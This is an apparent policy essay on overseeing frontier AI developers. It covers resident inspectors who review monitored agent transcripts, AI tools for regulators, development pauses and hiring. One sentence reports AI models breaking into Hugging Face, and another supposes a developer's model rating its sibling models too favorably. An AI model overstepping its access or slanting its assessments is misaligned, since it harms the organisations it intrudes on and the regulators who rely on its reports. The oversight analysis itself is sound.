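An inspector at an AI company would mostly need access to its records, including research plans, test results and the logs of AI agents, but also to the meetings where managers decide whether to release a model. At Anthropic, for example, monitoring software passes 50 transcripts of agent activity to human reviewers each week. A resident inspector could read those and another 50 chosen at random from the 100,000 or so that the software flags, to check whether it was ranking serious cases too low. Over a year, the random sample would probably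 reveal a mistake that affected one transcript in 900, but it could easily miss a rarer one.

The main advantage would be that an inspector could follow a model from its first internal use, when the EU AI Office may have no jurisdiction over it. The inspector would not have to wait for the company to notice a problem and report it.

The cost would be modest. Four inspectors at each of five developers and 40 support specialists would make a staff of 60. At IFP's estimate of about $460,000 per person, they would cost about $28 million a year, roughly what the White House requested for its whole testing centre in 2027.

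Developers could reasonably object that inspectors would learn secrets worth billions of dollars and might later work for a competitor. The pay gap makes this a serious concern. Von Knebel cites evidence that some American commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their last year in office. He also cites studies that found companies preferred to hire the tougher regulators. Barring inspectors from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation but also put off some recruits.

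Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already handle valuable secrets, so protecting AI developers' secrets is a manageable problem. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require their yearly auditors to read sensitive material on site and restrict what the auditors copy, and the same rules could apply to government inspectors. Political misuse may be harder to prevent. The White House has already decided which companies could use certain new models, and an administration could use inspectors to put pressure on a developer it disliked. Congress could limit this by making inspectors career civil servants and requiring them to send their findings to Congress as well as to the president.

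Most leading developers do their research in the United States, so European and British inspectors would need the developers' consent and probably the American government's too.

### AI tools for regulators

Agencies already use AI for routine work. Siegel Singh (2026) reports in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* that California's unemployment agency uses a Thomson Reuters algorithm to score applications for signs of fraud, and that the state's finance department plans to use generative AI to estimate what proposed laws would cost. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a chatbot that can summarise reports of side effects. CNN reported the next month that employees had found nonexistent studies in its output.

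Some agencies do not know what AI tools they have. California's technology department emailed other agencies twice, then told legislators that none of those agencies used a high-risk automated system. Siegel Singh calls this plainly wrong and cites the fraud scores as one counterexample. An agency that cannot list its own AI systems will struggle to check how well they work.

Reading a developer's records with AI would be fairly cheap. If each of Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts contained 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and a capable model cost $3 per million tokens, the regulator could read every transcript for $15,000 a week, or about $780,000 a year. Doing the same at five developers would cost $3.9 million a year.

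Deeper investigations cost far more. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the incident. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says the investigators worked unpaid, could not see all the relevant files, and used $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. IFP's full testing centre would have about $6 million a year for computing, enough for 15 investigations of that size if it did nothing else. Frazier fears a "tokenocracy" in which only those who can afford the computing power can hold developers to account. Ellen Goodman, a law professor on the same panel, called for a tax on tokens, which would raise more revenue as AI use grew.

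The strongest reason for caution about using AI models in oversight is that regulators would depend on the companies that develop them. A company could cut off the regulator's access, raise its prices or use the regulator's questions to work out what was under investigation. Its model might also rate the company's other models too favorably, and the regulator's staff might not notice. Running a downloadable model on government computers would solve the problems of access and secrecy, although the best closed models may do the work better.

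Regulators could also estimate how many faults a tool misses by planting 50 known faults in a set of records and asking the tool to find everything wrong. If it found 45 of those, or 90%, and also 180 real faults, the records would contain roughly 200 real faults, and the tool would have missed about 20. That estimate would be too low if the planted faults were easier to spot than the real ones. Even so, it would give the regulator a much better basis for trusting the tool than the maker's own test scores.

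### Slowing development

A capability threshold would slow a developer only when its model showed a dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish such thresholds and explain how test results affect whether they release a model or use it internally. But each developer would set its own thresholds within minimum requirements, and might set them too high.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one another 90. The secretary could renew the final order only with new findings. The bill's rules cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Barring them from lowering it is a mistake, because better algorithms let developers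 build equally capable models with less computing power.

Anthropic's draft uses similar definitions of catastrophe but would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from a president with a grudge. But the FRONTIER Act's approach is better for an imminent danger, because the order takes effect first and the company can challenge it afterwards.

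Other campaigners want to pause development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No government has enacted either proposal.

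The case for a pause is that it directly slows the growth of the regulator's workload, which a bigger budget cannot do. The NRC caught up partly because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. Developers have also asked for a slower pace, as Anthropic's chief executive did in September 2026, but each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. A national law that bound all of them would remove the fear of losing ground to domestic competitors.

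At the Broadband Breakfast panel in September, Lee Tiedrich, a former adviser at NIST, said that "pauses don't work". Developers in other countries could carry on, and inspectors would struggle to detect forbidden research inside a company that was still allowed to run its existing models. A pause would also delay useful products, including medicines. Goodman disagreed and argued for a pause to give governance time to catch up.

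A short pause in AI development would do little for a regulator that hires slowly. Suppose its workload normally doubles every year and its staff grow by 20%. During a six-month pause, staff would grow by about 10% and the workload per employee would fall by 9%. Once development resumed, the workload per employee would return to its original level in about two months. If the regulator doubled its staff during the pause, this would take about 16 months.

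A pause is therefore much more useful if the government has already prepared the laws, money and recruits it intends to add. Without that preparation, emergency orders for particular models would be a better use of political effort, because they take less of it and need fewer companies to cooperate.

### Pay and hiring

All five proposals depend on whether governments can hire people who understand frontier models. Even private verification requires officials who can tell a good test from a poor one. Higher pay would help, as Britain's special allowance for technical staff has. But agencies also lose candidates because they take months to make an offer.

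Siegel Singh recommends skills-based hiring, in which specialists judge candidates by what they can do. The United States Digital Service, a federal technology unit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used similar methods and spent less than half as much on recruitment as private companies do. She also suggests fellowships that use private money to place experts in government. These can start quickly, but the money should not come from AI developers or their investors.

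Congress can grant agencies special hiring powers, but agency leaders have to use them. Two years after receiving such powers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not used them.
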